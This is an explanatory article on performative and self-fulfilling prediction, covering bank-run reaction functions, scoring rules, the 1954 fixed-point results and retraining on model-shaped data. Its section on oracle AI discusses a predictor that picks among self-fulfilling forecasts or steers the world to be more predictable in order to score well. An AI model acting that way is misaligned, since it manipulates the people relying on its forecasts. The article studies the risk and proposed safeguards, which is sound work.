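# Self-fulfilling predictions and performative prediction in predictive AI

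## What does it mean for a prediction to change what it predicts?

A performative prediction is a prediction that changes the probability of the outcome it is about. The standard example is a forecast of a bank run. A bank lends out most of its deposits, so even a sound bank can fail if enough customers want their money on the same day. Suppose a newspaper forecasts that a run is likely. Some depositors read the forecast and withdraw their savings. Others see them queuing, conclude that the bank is in trouble, and join the queue. Each withdrawal makes the remaining depositors more likely to think the bank is insolvent, and together the withdrawals make it insolvent. Biggs (2011) calls this process positive feedback in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*.

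Forecasts about people often change the outcomes they predict, whereas weather forecasts don't affect the weather. Sociologists and economists have studied this effect since the middle of the twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers took it up later, as lenders, police forces and hospitals began to act on the output of statistical models. A low credit score, for instance, raises the price of a loan, which makes the borrower more likely to fail to repay. According to *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a prediction has this kind of effect only if somebody treats it as credible and a person or automated process then acts on it.

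### The reaction function

The link between announcement and outcome can be written as a function. In Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, the forecaster is a newspaper's AI system. If the newspaper announces that a run has probability p, then f(p) is the probability of a run once readers have reacted. This f is the reaction function, and in their example it is

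f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The formula is an invention, chosen for convenience; nobody measured it at a real bank. It does behave sensibly, since over almost the whole range a more alarming forecast makes a run more likely. Now put p = 0.1. The factor (p − 0.1) is zero, the whole product vanishes, and f(0.1) = 0.1. The same thing happens at 0.6, where (p − 0.6) is zero, and at 0.9, where (p − 0.9) is zero. A newspaper that announces any of these numbers turns out to be right. Announcing 0.5 gives a different result:

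f(0.5) = 0.5 − 1.5 × (0.4) × (−0.1) × (−0.4) = 0.5 − 0.024 = 0.476.

| Announced probability of a run | Probability once readers have reacted |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.246 |
| 0.5 | 0.476 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.821 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 |

A prediction with f(p) = p is a fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues take fixed points as their standard of honesty because a reader can conclude very little from p if it may be far from f(p). But more than one forecast can meet this standard. The same bank, with the same depositors on the same morning, could have a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run, depending on which of three truthful forecasts the newspaper prints. The state of the bank's books does not determine which of the three to print, and the depositors would care about the choice. Which one a forecaster would reach is a separate problem.

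### Influence and accuracy

Whether a forecast affected the outcome is one question, and whether it was correct is another. Much confusion comes from running them together.

Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, imagines an economist who uses worthless theories to forecast the collapse of Smith's bank, which is financially sound. When the economist publishes the forecast, customers rush to withdraw their money and the bank collapses. This is a self-fulfilling prediction in the full sense, because the announcement caused the collapse. If a bank's loans had already gone bad, a forecast of its collapse would also come true, but it would have done so even if nobody had read it. Biggs distinguishes the two cases by asking whether the outcome would have been different if people had believed something else. It would have been for Smith's bank, but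 not for the bank with bad loans, where the forecaster was simply right.

The equation f(p) = p is not enough to make this distinction. If the chance of failure is 0.3 whatever is announced, then f is constant and 0.3 is its fixed point. Oesterheld and colleagues use "fixed point" and "self-fulfilling" interchangeably, which is convenient in the mathematics, but a fixed point is true because of the announcement only if the probability would have been different without it.

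A prediction can also make an event more or less likely without settling whether it happens. In another of Kopec's examples, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among the decided voters in an election, and ten undecided voters plan to toss coins. Jones has a 1 in 1,024 chance of winning, because all ten coins must land in his favour. An analyst then announces on television that Jones will win, and 18 people who had planned to stay at home vote for him. Now Jones loses only if all ten coins go to Smith. It would be absurd to exclude this case because the broadcast did not make his victory certain. Kopec therefore counts a prediction as self-fulfilling, in a weak sense, if publishing it raises the probability of the predicted event, and as self-frustrating if publishing it lowers that probability.

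A prediction that lowers the probability of its own outcome is more commonly called "self-defeating." In *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, Harel (2026) takes the classic example from a 1963 paper by Buck. An agricultural economist predicts a glut of wheat and a sharp fall in its price. So many farmers believe the forecast and plant other crops that the glut never happens, and the price may even rise a little.

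A self-defeating forecast can still be accurate if it is stated as a probability. In Buck's story, a flat statement that the price will fall is wrong. But suppose that a bank faces a 0.8 chance of a run if no forecast appears, and that publishing a forecast p prompts the central bank to offer emergency loans, with larger loans for higher p, so that the chance of a run becomes f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If a newspaper prints 0.8, the chance falls to 0.32, and the forecast is far too high. If it prints 0.5, the chance falls to 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, which matches the forecast.

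A forecast can also be wrong when a higher forecast leads to a higher outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe companies whose investors and customers pay attention to profit forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70 per cent of what it would have earned with no forecast, plus 60 per cent of the forecast figure. If a company would have earned 6 with no forecast, and the forecast is 6, its profit is 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The forecast would have been correct if it had not been published. A published forecast of 10.5 would have come true, since 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5.

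This matters to anyone who judges a forecaster by results. If publishing a prediction guarantees the event, the event will happen whether or not the forecaster's theory is true, so, as Kopec points out, observing it is no evidence for the theory. Weaker influence distorts the evidence in less obvious ways. Kopec imagines three voters who each toss a coin to choose between two candidates, X and Y, and considers the hypothesis that voter A will choose X. Without an announcement, X wins with probability 3/4 if the hypothesis is true and 1/4 if it is false, so a victory for X favours the hypothesis by three to one. If an announcement that X will win sways voter B to X, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and the same victory favours the hypothesis by only two to one. Other patterns of influence can make the victory stronger evidence for the hypothesis than it would be without an announcement,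 or even make it evidence against the hypothesis.

Harel objects that nobody can observe what would have happened without an announcement, and proposes that scientists instead check whether the theory predicted well before people believed its predictions and badly afterwards. This comparison works only if little else changed between the two periods, which is a strong assumption for a wheat market.

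### Paying for honest forecasts

People who buy forecasts have long had a way to reward honesty. A proper scoring rule is a payment for probability forecasts under which a forecaster expects to earn most by reporting what they really believe. The rule is strictly proper if every other report earns less. One such rule is the quadratic score,

S(p, i) = 2pᵢ − ‖p‖²,

where pᵢ is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome i that actually occurred, and ‖p‖² is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities in the forecast.

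Take an analyst who seals a forecast in an envelope that nobody will open until the matter is settled. The analyst believes that a run has probability 0.3. An honest report puts 0.3 on a run and 0.7 on no run, and the squares sum to 0.09 + 0.49 = 0.58. If the run happens the score is 0.6 − 0.58 = 0.02, and if it does not the score is 1.4 − 0.58 = 0.82. The analyst therefore expects 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.7 × 0.82 = 0.58. Hedging at 0.5 would bring a score of 0.5 either way. Playing the danger down to 0.1 would also bring 0.5 on average. In general, if the true probability is q and the report is p, the expected score is

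q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)².

The report appears only in the last term, which is a penalty for distance from the truth. The analyst does best by reporting p = q, which makes that penalty zero.

The argument assumes that q stays where it is while the analyst chooses p. For a sealed envelope that is true. For a newspaper forecast it is false, because the probability of a run is now f(p), and the expected score becomes

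f(p)² + (1 − f(p))² − 2(p − f(p))².

The score still includes a penalty for inaccuracy, but the term before it, which the analyst could not affect before, now depends on the report. That term is 1 when the outcome is certain in either direction and only 0.5 when the outcome is a coin toss. An announcement that makes the event more predictable can therefore raise the score, sometimes by more than the penalty lowers it. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for any strictly proper rule, there are reaction functions whose only fixed point is not the highest-scoring report.

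The problem extends well beyond newspapers. The logarithmic score, which equals the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is also strictly proper, and developers minimise its negative when they train language models to predict text. A system trained this way does not necessarily try to influence events. The formula shows which reports would score highest, but a forecaster that does not know f, or never takes it into account, will not search for them.

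### Systems that only answer questions

An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, which is essentially the definition in *Thinking inside the box*, a paper on using and controlling such systems. An oracle might estimate the chance of a bank run, but it would not move deposits, write to the regulator or trade the bank's shares.

Some researchers think such a system would be safer than one that acts, mainly because a capable system that pursues almost any goal has a use for money, influence and its own continued operation. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, argue that a system can predict the behaviour of agents who want such things without being an agent itself. It could forecast in detail how a swindler would deceive a customer without being inclined to deceive anybody. They call a predictor disinterested if its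 makers give it no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about, and they expect it to be useful for forecasting, for scientific work and as a check on AI systems that do act. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, offer the more modest reason that an oracle's narrower domain may make it easier to match its aims to its designers' intentions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke suppose, for the sake of argument, that engineers have perfectly confined an oracle, but it can still affect the world through what it tells people. In Rubi and Johannes's example, everyone trusts a stock-market oracle. If it forecasts a rise, people buy and prices rise, while forecasting a fall would make them sell and push prices down. Either forecast would be correct, so requiring accuracy does not determine which one it gives. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which otherwise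 argues for building non-agentic AI, concedes that a purely predictive system could in effect be free to choose among such self-fulfilling predictions. Rubi and Johannes observe that asking the oracle to choose the forecast that is better for humanity would require somebody to specify what is better for humanity, a task people turned to oracles partly to avoid.

*Dreams of Friendliness*, an essay on AI that is friendly to human interests, asks whether an oracle thinks about the consequences of its answers, and whether it cares about them as its users do. A predictor often has to think about consequences. For example, nobody can correctly forecast a bank run in public, except by luck, without some understanding of how depositors will respond to the forecast. A predictor cares about consequences, in the sense relevant here, if it gives one forecast rather than another because of what that forecast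 will cause. Does a system that only predicts come to care in this sense?

Rubi and Johannes fear that rewarding accuracy could be enough to produce a predictor that makes the world more predictable, since a more predictable world is easier to predict accurately. Bengio and colleagues accept that this could happen if developers trained or selected a predictor by its errors after deployment. They propose forbidding this and letting no training signal depend on what a deployed prediction causes, a condition they call consequence-invariant training. The risk therefore depends largely on whether developers measure accuracy against a fixed body of data or against outcomes that occur after people have seen the forecast.

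## Can a published forecast be right when people react to it?

Oesterheld and colleagues designed their bank-run function to have three fixed points, but nothing so far shows that a real public's reaction has any. In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that it has none, because once enough people believe a forecast, their reactions make it fail. For example, if manufacturers believe that a slump will come in the autumn, they cut their orders in the summer, and the slump comes early.

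According to *It Is “In Principle” Impossible to Use Economic Theory and Statistics* (2020), Morgenstern also thought economic forecasting impossible in principle because economic data are too few and too unlike one another to support statistical induction. The paper adds that he contradicted himself. His objections about data would apply equally to an unpublished forecast, whereas his argument about people's reactions depends on publication.

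He illustrated it with a chase from the Sherlock Holmes stories. Holmes leaves London on the Dover train with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. If Moriarty is heading for Dover, Holmes should get off at an earlier stop. But Moriarty may foresee this and stop there too. Then Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end. *Correct Foresight, Perfect Foresight, and Intertemporal Equilibrium* (2017) recounts that Morgenstern later used the same story to argue that the idea of perfect foresight contradicts itself.

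The chase shows that reactions can defeat a forecast. If a newspaper printed the station where Holmes would get off, Moriarty would go there and Holmes would go somewhere else. Morgenstern concluded that reactions must always defeat a forecast, but most farmers, shoppers and voters lack Holmes's strong incentive to falsify one. In their 1944 book on game theory, Morgenstern and the mathematician John von Neumann resolved the chase by having each man choose his station at random, with odds that the other could not exploit even if he knew them.

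### Prophecies that come true

Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, described the opposite case. He began with a maxim from the sociologist W. I. Thomas: "If men define situations as real, they are real in their consequences." Sociologists call this the Thomas theorem. Merton illustrated it with a parable set in 1932, in which a false rumour of insolvency starts a run on the Last National Bank and ruins it.

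In Merton's definition, a self-fulfilling prophecy starts as a false belief and leads people to behave in a way that makes it true. He required the belief to be false at first because he wanted to explain how errors survive. Someone who starts a false rumour that a bank is failing, for example, can later point to its closed doors as proof. Merton applied the idea mainly to racial discrimination. White trade unionists excluded Black workers because they saw them as strikebreakers. Exclusion left many Black workers with little choice but to take the jobs employers offered during strikes, and the unionists then cited this as evidence. Merton observed that Black strikebreaking had virtually disappeared in industries where unions admitted Black members.

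Merton mentioned the "suicidal prophecy," which defeats itself, only in a footnote, and set it aside. He did not ask whether a forecaster who understood the depositors could have published a figure that would prove accurate. His remedy was to change how people react. In the 1920s an average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations, and in the four years around the 1929 crash the average was 2,276. In the twelve years after Congress created federal deposit insurance, it was 28. Insured depositors have little reason to join a bank run, so the reaction function becomes almost flat. However, Congress passed other banking laws in the same period, and the economy recovered, so the figures do not isolate the effect of insurance.

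In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper used the name "Oedipus effect" for a prediction's influence on the event it predicts, whether it helps cause the event or prevent it. In the legend, an oracle warns a king that his son will kill him. The king abandons the baby, so the grown Oedipus does not recognise his father when they meet, and kills him in a fight. The book argues against historicism, the belief that social science can discover laws for predicting the course of history. It gives the example of a forecast that share prices will rise for three days and then fall. Investors who believe it sell on the third day, so prices fall earlier than forecast. A detailed public calendar of future events would likewise lead people to act in ways that made it wrong. The share-price example shows how one forecast fails, but not that every other forecast would have failed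 too. Popper's main argument against historical prophecy was instead that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow.

Merton thought such effects occur only in human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Popper at first agreed, but later decided that expectations play a similar role in biology. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) discusses a mechanical counterexample from the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum, an automatic fire-control system that corrects a weapon's aim when it predicts a miss. The comet differs from the bank because nothing that acts on a prediction about the comet can change its orbit.

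Later authors keep rediscovering Merton's idea under new names, and Biggs lists "bootstrapped induction" and "Barnesian performativity" among them. Others use "reflexivity" more broadly, for feedback in which beliefs and the things they describe change each other. The investor George Soros argues that opinions about a company move its share price, and that a high price improves the business by letting it raise money cheaply. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote of "looping effects" in the classification of people. A psychiatric diagnosis changes how patients see themselves and behave, until it no longer fits them and doctors revise it. Here both the reaction and the meaning of the prediction change over time, so it is harder even to define a correct forecast.

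### The replies of 1954

Two papers published in 1954 rejected the claim that a published forecast cannot be right when people react to it. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani wrote about the price of a commodity, and Herbert Simon wrote about elections, in which a published poll might create a bandwagon for the leader or sympathy for the underdog. According to *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023), both papers start from a private prediction, one that would be correct if the forecaster kept it secret, and ask whether some public prediction would also be correct. They prove that a correct public prediction exists if the outcome stays within fixed limits and depends continuously on the prediction, so that a small change in the prediction never causes a sudden jump in the outcome.

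For a single probability, a drawing can prove that some published forecast will be correct even when people react to it, provided the outcome changes without jumps as the forecast changes. The forecast p runs along the bottom of a square and the outcome f(p) runs up its side, both from 0 to 1. Correct forecasts lie on the diagonal, where f(p) = p. The graph of f starts on or above the diagonal, because f(0) cannot be less than 0, and ends on or below it, because f(1) cannot be more than 1. Since the graph has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere. This is true whether the graph slopes up or down, so the argument also covers self-defeating forecasts.

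Brouwer's fixed-point theorem extends the result to forecasts of several quantities at once, such as the prices of many goods. The theorem implies that if somebody spreads a map of the Netherlands on the ground in the Netherlands, one point of the map lies exactly over the place it represents. Continuity is essential here too, because cutting the map in half and inverting the halves can leave no such point, according to the website Theorem of the Day.

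Suppose that candidate A would win 54 per cent of the vote if nobody published a poll. Suppose also that for every percentage point by which a published forecast puts A above 50, a bandwagon adds 0.4 of a point to A's result. The reaction function now gives a vote share:

f(p) = 0.54 + 0.4(p − 0.5).

If a pollster publishes the private prediction of 54 per cent, it will be wrong, because A will get 55.6 per cent. The pollster can publish a correct forecast by solving f(p) = p, which gives p = 0.34/0.6, or about 56.7 per cent. If voters favour the underdog instead, the 0.4 becomes −0.4 and the correct forecast is about 52.9 per cent.

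| Reaction of voters | A's share if the pollster publishes 54% | Forecast that comes true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Bandwagon | 55.6% | 56.7% |
| Bandwagon, half as strong | 54.8% | 55.0% |
| Underdog | 52.4% | 52.9% |

Voters come in whole numbers, so a real vote share changes in steps rather than continuously, but this matters little in a large electorate. If the actual result is the value of a continuous f rounded to the nearest voter, the forecast is off by at most half a vote.

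With a larger jump, every possible forecast can be badly wrong. Suppose a central bank rescues a troubled bank only when the newspaper puts the chance of a run at one half or more. A rescue always prevents the run, and without one the run always happens. Then f(p) = 1 for every p below 0.5, and f(p) = 0 from 0.5 upwards. If the newspaper prints 0.3, the run happens and it should have printed 1. But if it prints 1, the bank is rescued and it should have printed 0. Every forecast is wrong by at least one half, because the graph of f jumps over the diagonal. Morgenstern is right about cases like this. Such thresholds are common, because officials often need a rule for when to step in.

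### What the theorem leaves open

Grunberg and Modigliani were too optimistic in concluding that the serious difficulties of social forecasting are those of private prediction. Jordan (1980) continued their work in *On the predictability of economic events*, using a model of an exchange economy under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. Grunberg later wrote, more cautiously, that a correct prediction exists in most cases of self-defeating public predictions.

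Even when a correct forecast exists, the proof gives no method for finding it. A pollster who does not know f could publish a figure, see the result, and publish that result as the next forecast. With the bandwagon effect above, the forecasts would be 54, 55.6, 56.2 and so on, approaching 56.7. But this would require a series of elections in which nothing else changed, and a strong enough underdog effect would make each correction overshoot by more than the last.

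A forecaster who knows f can solve the equation, but knowing f requires a great deal of information. Palacio-Vera points out that people's reaction depends on how far they believe the forecast, so each degree of belief has its own correct prediction. If the pollster publishes 56.7 per cent and voters turn out to be half as responsive as the pollster assumed, A gets about 55.3 per cent, and the correct forecast would have been 55. Such errors can persist in markets. Palacio-Vera cites 1964 work by Rothschild on farm prices, in which suppliers decide how much to produce based on the price they expect. Under suitable conditions, the price settles into equilibrium after a few diminishing swings if public forecasts are perfect, but never reaches it if they are imperfect.

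Palacio-Vera's own model requires less knowledge. The people in it revise their expectations after each mistake and are of two types. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, while "trackers" do the same as others, like depositors in a bank run. If a significant proportion are hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster does not know how many people will believe it. If everybody is a tracker and believes the forecaster, a public forecast can be correct even when no correct private forecast was available, so the forecaster needs credibility more than a sound theory. Under the much older assumption of rational expectations, which the economist John Muth proposed in 1961, people's expectations already agree, on average, with the model's own forecast.

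The 1954 theorem also allows for several correct forecasts, as with the bank, where a published forecast of a 10, 60 or 90 per cent chance of a run would be correct. In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) regards this as the real problem with asking an oracle for an answer that stays true once people have read it, because choosing among the correct answers is itself an act. He proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities fixed by a rule laid down in advance, so that it doesn't have to make that choice.

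### Learning a correct forecast by trial

Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, returned to Morgenstern's question using machine learning. His approach does not require f to be continuous or known to the forecaster, but the forecaster does need many attempts. People arrive one at a time with features x, such as age and smoking history. The forecaster announces a probability p that this person will develop heart disease and later sees the outcome y, which is 1 if they do and 0 if they do not. The forecast may affect the outcome in any way, and a small change in p may even make the person's risk jump. Perdomo's example of such a jump comes from schools, where counsellors often give extra attention to pupils whose predicted probabilities fall below a cut-off.

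He also assumes that the forecast does not change who arrives or what their features are, and that each outcome depends only on that person's own features and forecast, in the same way throughout. These assumptions exclude a hospital where an alarming forecast for one patient leaves another without a bed, and a public that gradually learns to distrust the forecaster.

Perdomo also sets a stricter standard of correctness. In his reading, the 1954 papers required only that the average forecast match the average outcome. A doctor could meet that requirement by telling every patient 0.3, provided that 30 per cent of them fell ill. Perdomo wants forecasts to be "outcome indistinguishable," an idea that Dwork, Hays and colleagues (2024), in *From Fairness to Infinity*, explain by comparing two worlds. In the real world, people fall ill or stay well. In the simulated world, a computer decides each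 person's fate by tossing a coin weighted according to the forecast. The forecasts are outcome indistinguishable if no test on an agreed list can tell the records of one world from those of the other. For yes-or-no outcomes this is equivalent to requiring, for every test c on a corresponding list,

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E is the average over people and ε is a small tolerance. If c equals 1 for everybody, the formula compares the overall averages. If c equals 1 for smokers over sixty and 0 for everyone else, it checks whether the forecasts are right on average for that group. A longer list makes a stricter standard. Forecasts that pass can look like the work of a passive observer, even though they helped to cause the outcomes.

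Perdomo deals with jumps by letting the forecaster randomise. In his example, the event has probability p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every forecast is therefore wrong by one percentage point. Now let the forecaster toss a fair coin between announcing 0.5 and announcing a very slightly higher number, 0.5 + α. Half of the forecasts are one point too low and half are one point too high, so the average forecast equals the average outcome exactly. For any other test c that depends on the forecast, the remaining error is

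(0.01/2) × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

This shrinks to nothing as α does, provided that c is continuous, which means that it treats nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

The proviso matters because a test that counts errors as positive for forecasts up to 0.5 and negative above it would find a discrepancy of one point however the forecaster randomised. Even when randomising makes the long-run record accurate, it does not make the individual forecasts correct. In the central bank example, a newspaper that tosses a coin between printing 0.499 and 0.5 will see a run half the time, which agrees well with its average forecast. But a reader who knows the bank's rule and sees 0.499 can be certain that a run is coming. Newspaper readers see the number that the coin selected, whereas Moriarty knows Holmes's odds but not which station Holmes has drawn.

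To find such a predictor, Perdomo starts with a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. K29, an existing algorithm for this game, adds up the errors of earlier forecasts in similar cases, giving more weight to the closest matches. If forecasts near 0.2 were too low for similar people and forecasts near 0.8 were too high, K29 searches for a forecast in between at which the weighted errors cancel. Such a forecast exists for the same reason that the graph of a continuous f must cross the diagonal. The curve here is the weighted sum of errors, which K29 computes from the forecaster's own records. It is continuous because the designer chose a smooth measure of similarity, so the public's reaction does not have to be continuous.

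After n people, the forecaster has used n successive prediction rules. The finished predictor picks one of them at random for each new person. Its error on the tests shrinks roughly as 1/√n, so halving the error takes four times as many people. No method can improve on that rate in general, even when forecasts influence nobody. For a finite list of continuous tests, the computation is manageable and grows with the square of n times the number of tests. Because the method needs repeated trials, it could help a clinic that sees thousands of similar patients find good forecasts without knowing how patients react, but it could not help a pollster facing a single election.

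Passing these tests does not make a forecast useful. In Perdomo's example, the randomising forecaster always announces about 0.5, and the event then happens about half the time. The average squared error is about 0.25, the worst that any forecast in the example produces. A forecaster who always announced 0 would be off by one percentage point, because the event would happen 1 per cent of the time, but the average squared error would be only 0.01. Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes, predictors that pass a suitable list of tests are also performatively stable, meaning that retraining them on the data they generate would not improve them. He concludes that a good predictor has to steer outcomes as well as match them.

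He uses "good" to mean low predictive error, which is not the same as good for the people concerned. Suppose the event in his example is a heart attack. If the announced forecast is 0.5, about half of the patients have a heart attack. If it is 0, one in a hundred do, and if it is 1, ninety-nine in a hundred do. Forecasts of 0 and 1 have the same squared error, so a predictor chosen for accuracy alone could end up with either. Perdomo notes that designers can instead use a loss function that favours particular outcomes, but then somebody has to decide which ones.

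## What happens when a model is retrained on data it has shaped?

Organisations usually deal with a predictive model's errors by retraining it. A bank, for example, fits a new model to last year's loans and uses it to assess this year's applicants. But last year's model helped determine who got credit and at what interest rate. If a high rate pushes a borrower into default, that default enters the next training set as evidence that such borrowers are risky. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) gives the standard mathematical account of this loop.

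### Stable and optimal models

A model is a formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on an example z. Ordinary machine learning assumes that examples come from a fixed distribution and looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Perdomo and colleagues instead write D(θ) for the distribution of examples after model θ is deployed, and call D the distribution map. It is the counterpart of the reaction function f(p) but covers more kinds of change. For example, a bank's model can change who applies for a loan and what they put on the form, as well as how many of them default. Because the map depends only on the current model, it leaves out any lasting effects of earlier models.

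The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(z; θ)], with z drawn from D(θ).

A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's loss on the data it would itself produce. A deployed model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower loss on the data the deployed model produces. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that stability is much easier to check. Retraining the deployed model once on that data will show whether it is stable, but certifying that it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model.

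Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin. Each coin carries a mark x, either +1 or −1. A forecaster announces that the probability of heads is 1/2 + θx, and the true probability then becomes

1/2 + μx + εθx.

Here μ is the coin's bias without any forecast, and ε is the strength of the feedback. In this example both are 0.2, and the coins are marked +1 (the others are their mirror image). If the forecasts had no effect, these coins would land heads 70 per cent of the time, and ordinary learning would give θ = μ = 0.2. But announcing 0.7 raises the true probability of heads to 0.74. Retraining on the new tosses gives θ = 0.24, which raises the probability again, to 0.748. Each round replaces θ with μ + εθ, and θ converges to the value that this update leaves unchanged, μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25.

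| θ | Announced probability | True probability | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (ordinary learning) | 0.700 | 0.740 | 0.1940 |
| 0.24 | 0.740 | 0.748 | 0.1886 |
| 0.248 | 0.748 | 0.7496 | 0.1877 |
| 0.25 (stable) | 0.750 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.833 | 0.767 | 0.1833 |

The stable forecast is exactly right, but it does not have the lowest error. Error is lowest at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333, where the forecaster dishonestly announces a probability of 0.833 when the true probability is only about 0.767. As with the quadratic score, making the outcome more predictable can reduce the error by more than the inaccuracy adds. Here, overstating the probability lowers the part of the error due to the toss's own unpredictability from 0.1875 to about 0.1789, while the inaccuracy adds only about 0.0044.

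### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues call the retraining procedure repeated risk minimisation. In each round, the analyst deploys the model with the lowest average loss on the data that the previous model shaped. Their main theorem gives conditions under which the procedure converges, in terms of three quantities.

The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can move when the model changes. If two models are a distance r apart, the distributions they produce are at most εr apart. The distance between distributions is the "earth mover's distance," the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the model or the data change. The strong convexity γ is a minimum curvature. The loss, plotted against the parameters, is a bowl that curves upward at least that much in every direction.

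If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Suppose two models are a distance r apart. The data they produce differ by at most εr, so the slopes of the average loss on the two data sets differ by at most βεr. For a bowl-shaped loss with curvature γ, a change of that size in the slope moves the minimum by at most βεr/γ. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the models by at most εβ/γ. When this factor is below 1, the distance shrinks towards zero, so models from all starting points converge to the same one. In the coin example, the factor is 0.2, and the successive distances from the stable point are 0.05, 0.01 and 0.002.

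Without such conditions, retraining may never settle on a forecast. Perdomo and colleagues give an example that is mathematically the same as the case of the central bank whose rescue threshold makes every forecast wrong. In their example, no forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between forecasts of 1 and 0. The forecast with the lowest squared error is 0.5.

Retraining can fail to settle even when the public's reaction has no sudden jumps. Suppose that the loss is yθ, where θ lies between −1 and 1, and that the outcome y equals εθ, where ε is positive. For any fixed nonzero y, the loss is a straight line in θ, so its lowest point is at one end of the range. If θ is slightly positive, so is y, and retraining moves θ to −1. Then y is negative, and retraining moves θ to 1. θ keeps switching between −1 and 1 however small ε is, although a stable model exists at 0.

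### People who respond to the rule

One important source of such feedback is people who adapt to a decision rule to get a better result. Strategic classification studies this behavior, and *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* (Podimata, 2025) surveys the field. An institution announces a rule, people spend effort or money to change their features, and the institution applies the rule to the changed features. In performative prediction, D(θ) is the distribution of features and outcomes after people have adapted to the rule θ. The performatively optimal rule corresponds to a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which the institution moves first and chooses the best rule given how people will respond.

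Podimata distinguishes gaming from improvement. Someone who opens more credit accounts may get a better score without becoming more likely to repay, while a student who works harder to pass an admission test becomes a better candidate. Both actions change the data, but only studying changes the quality the institution is trying to predict. Most models in this literature assume that people know the decision rule exactly, which Podimata considers far from the truth.

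Perdomo and colleagues simulated retraining in a case of pure gaming. They took 18,357 records from a public credit-scoring data set, about 45 per cent of which belonged to people who had defaulted. The simulated lender used logistic regression, a standard formula for turning features into a probability, to predict default from ten features. Applicants could manipulate three of these: the share of their available credit they used, their number of open credit lines and their number of real-estate loans. Each applicant weighed a lower predicted risk against a penalty that grew with the square of the change. The best response was to shift each of the three features by ε times the model's weight on it, in the direction that lowered the predicted risk. A larger ε means that manipulation is easier.

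Retraining converged within a few rounds for small ε and diverged for large ε. The researchers also tried a gentler procedure, in which the lender takes one small step towards a better fit and then redeploys. It also converged for small ε, even though none of the settings met the condition they had proved sufficient for its convergence, so the theoretical thresholds are cautious for this problem. However, the researchers assumed how applicants would react, so the simulation shows how the procedure behaves under a given kind of gaming but doesn't measure how much gaming real lenders face.

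### Why a stable model can be a poor one

Perdomo and colleagues also prove that a stable model cannot be too far from an optimal one. The distance between them is at most

2Lε/γ,

where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. If the feedback is weak and the bowl is steep, retraining therefore ends near the optimum.

For stronger feedback, the bound can be too loose to be useful. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) constructs problems in which the only stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. For a simple version, suppose the coin has no bias of its own (μ = 0) but the feedback is 0.75. If the forecaster announces p, the true probability of heads is 0.5 + 0.75(p − 0.5).

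Suppose a coin's chance of landing heads depends on the forecast announced. A forecaster who starts by announcing a probability of 1 sees heads 87.5 per cent of the time, with an average squared error of 0.125. Retraining on these tosses gives a forecast of 0.875, which would have reduced the error on them to 0.109. But when the forecaster announces 0.875, the coin lands heads only 78.1 per cent of the time, and the error rises to 0.180. The next round of retraining raises it to 0.210. Each new forecast fits the previous tosses better but has a higher error on the tosses that follow its announcement. The forecasts approach 0.5, which exactly matches the coin's chance of heads when announced but has an error of 0.25, the highest that any forecast can produce here.

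By the theorem on retraining, retraining is sure to converge when the feedback ε is below γ/β. This coin meets that condition, since ε is 0.75 and γ/β is 1. In the family of problems that Miller and colleagues construct, the stable model is the worst one whenever ε exceeds γ/(2β). Retraining therefore reliably finds the worst model when ε is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. That model's risk can exceed the minimum by any amount if the parameters can range widely enough.

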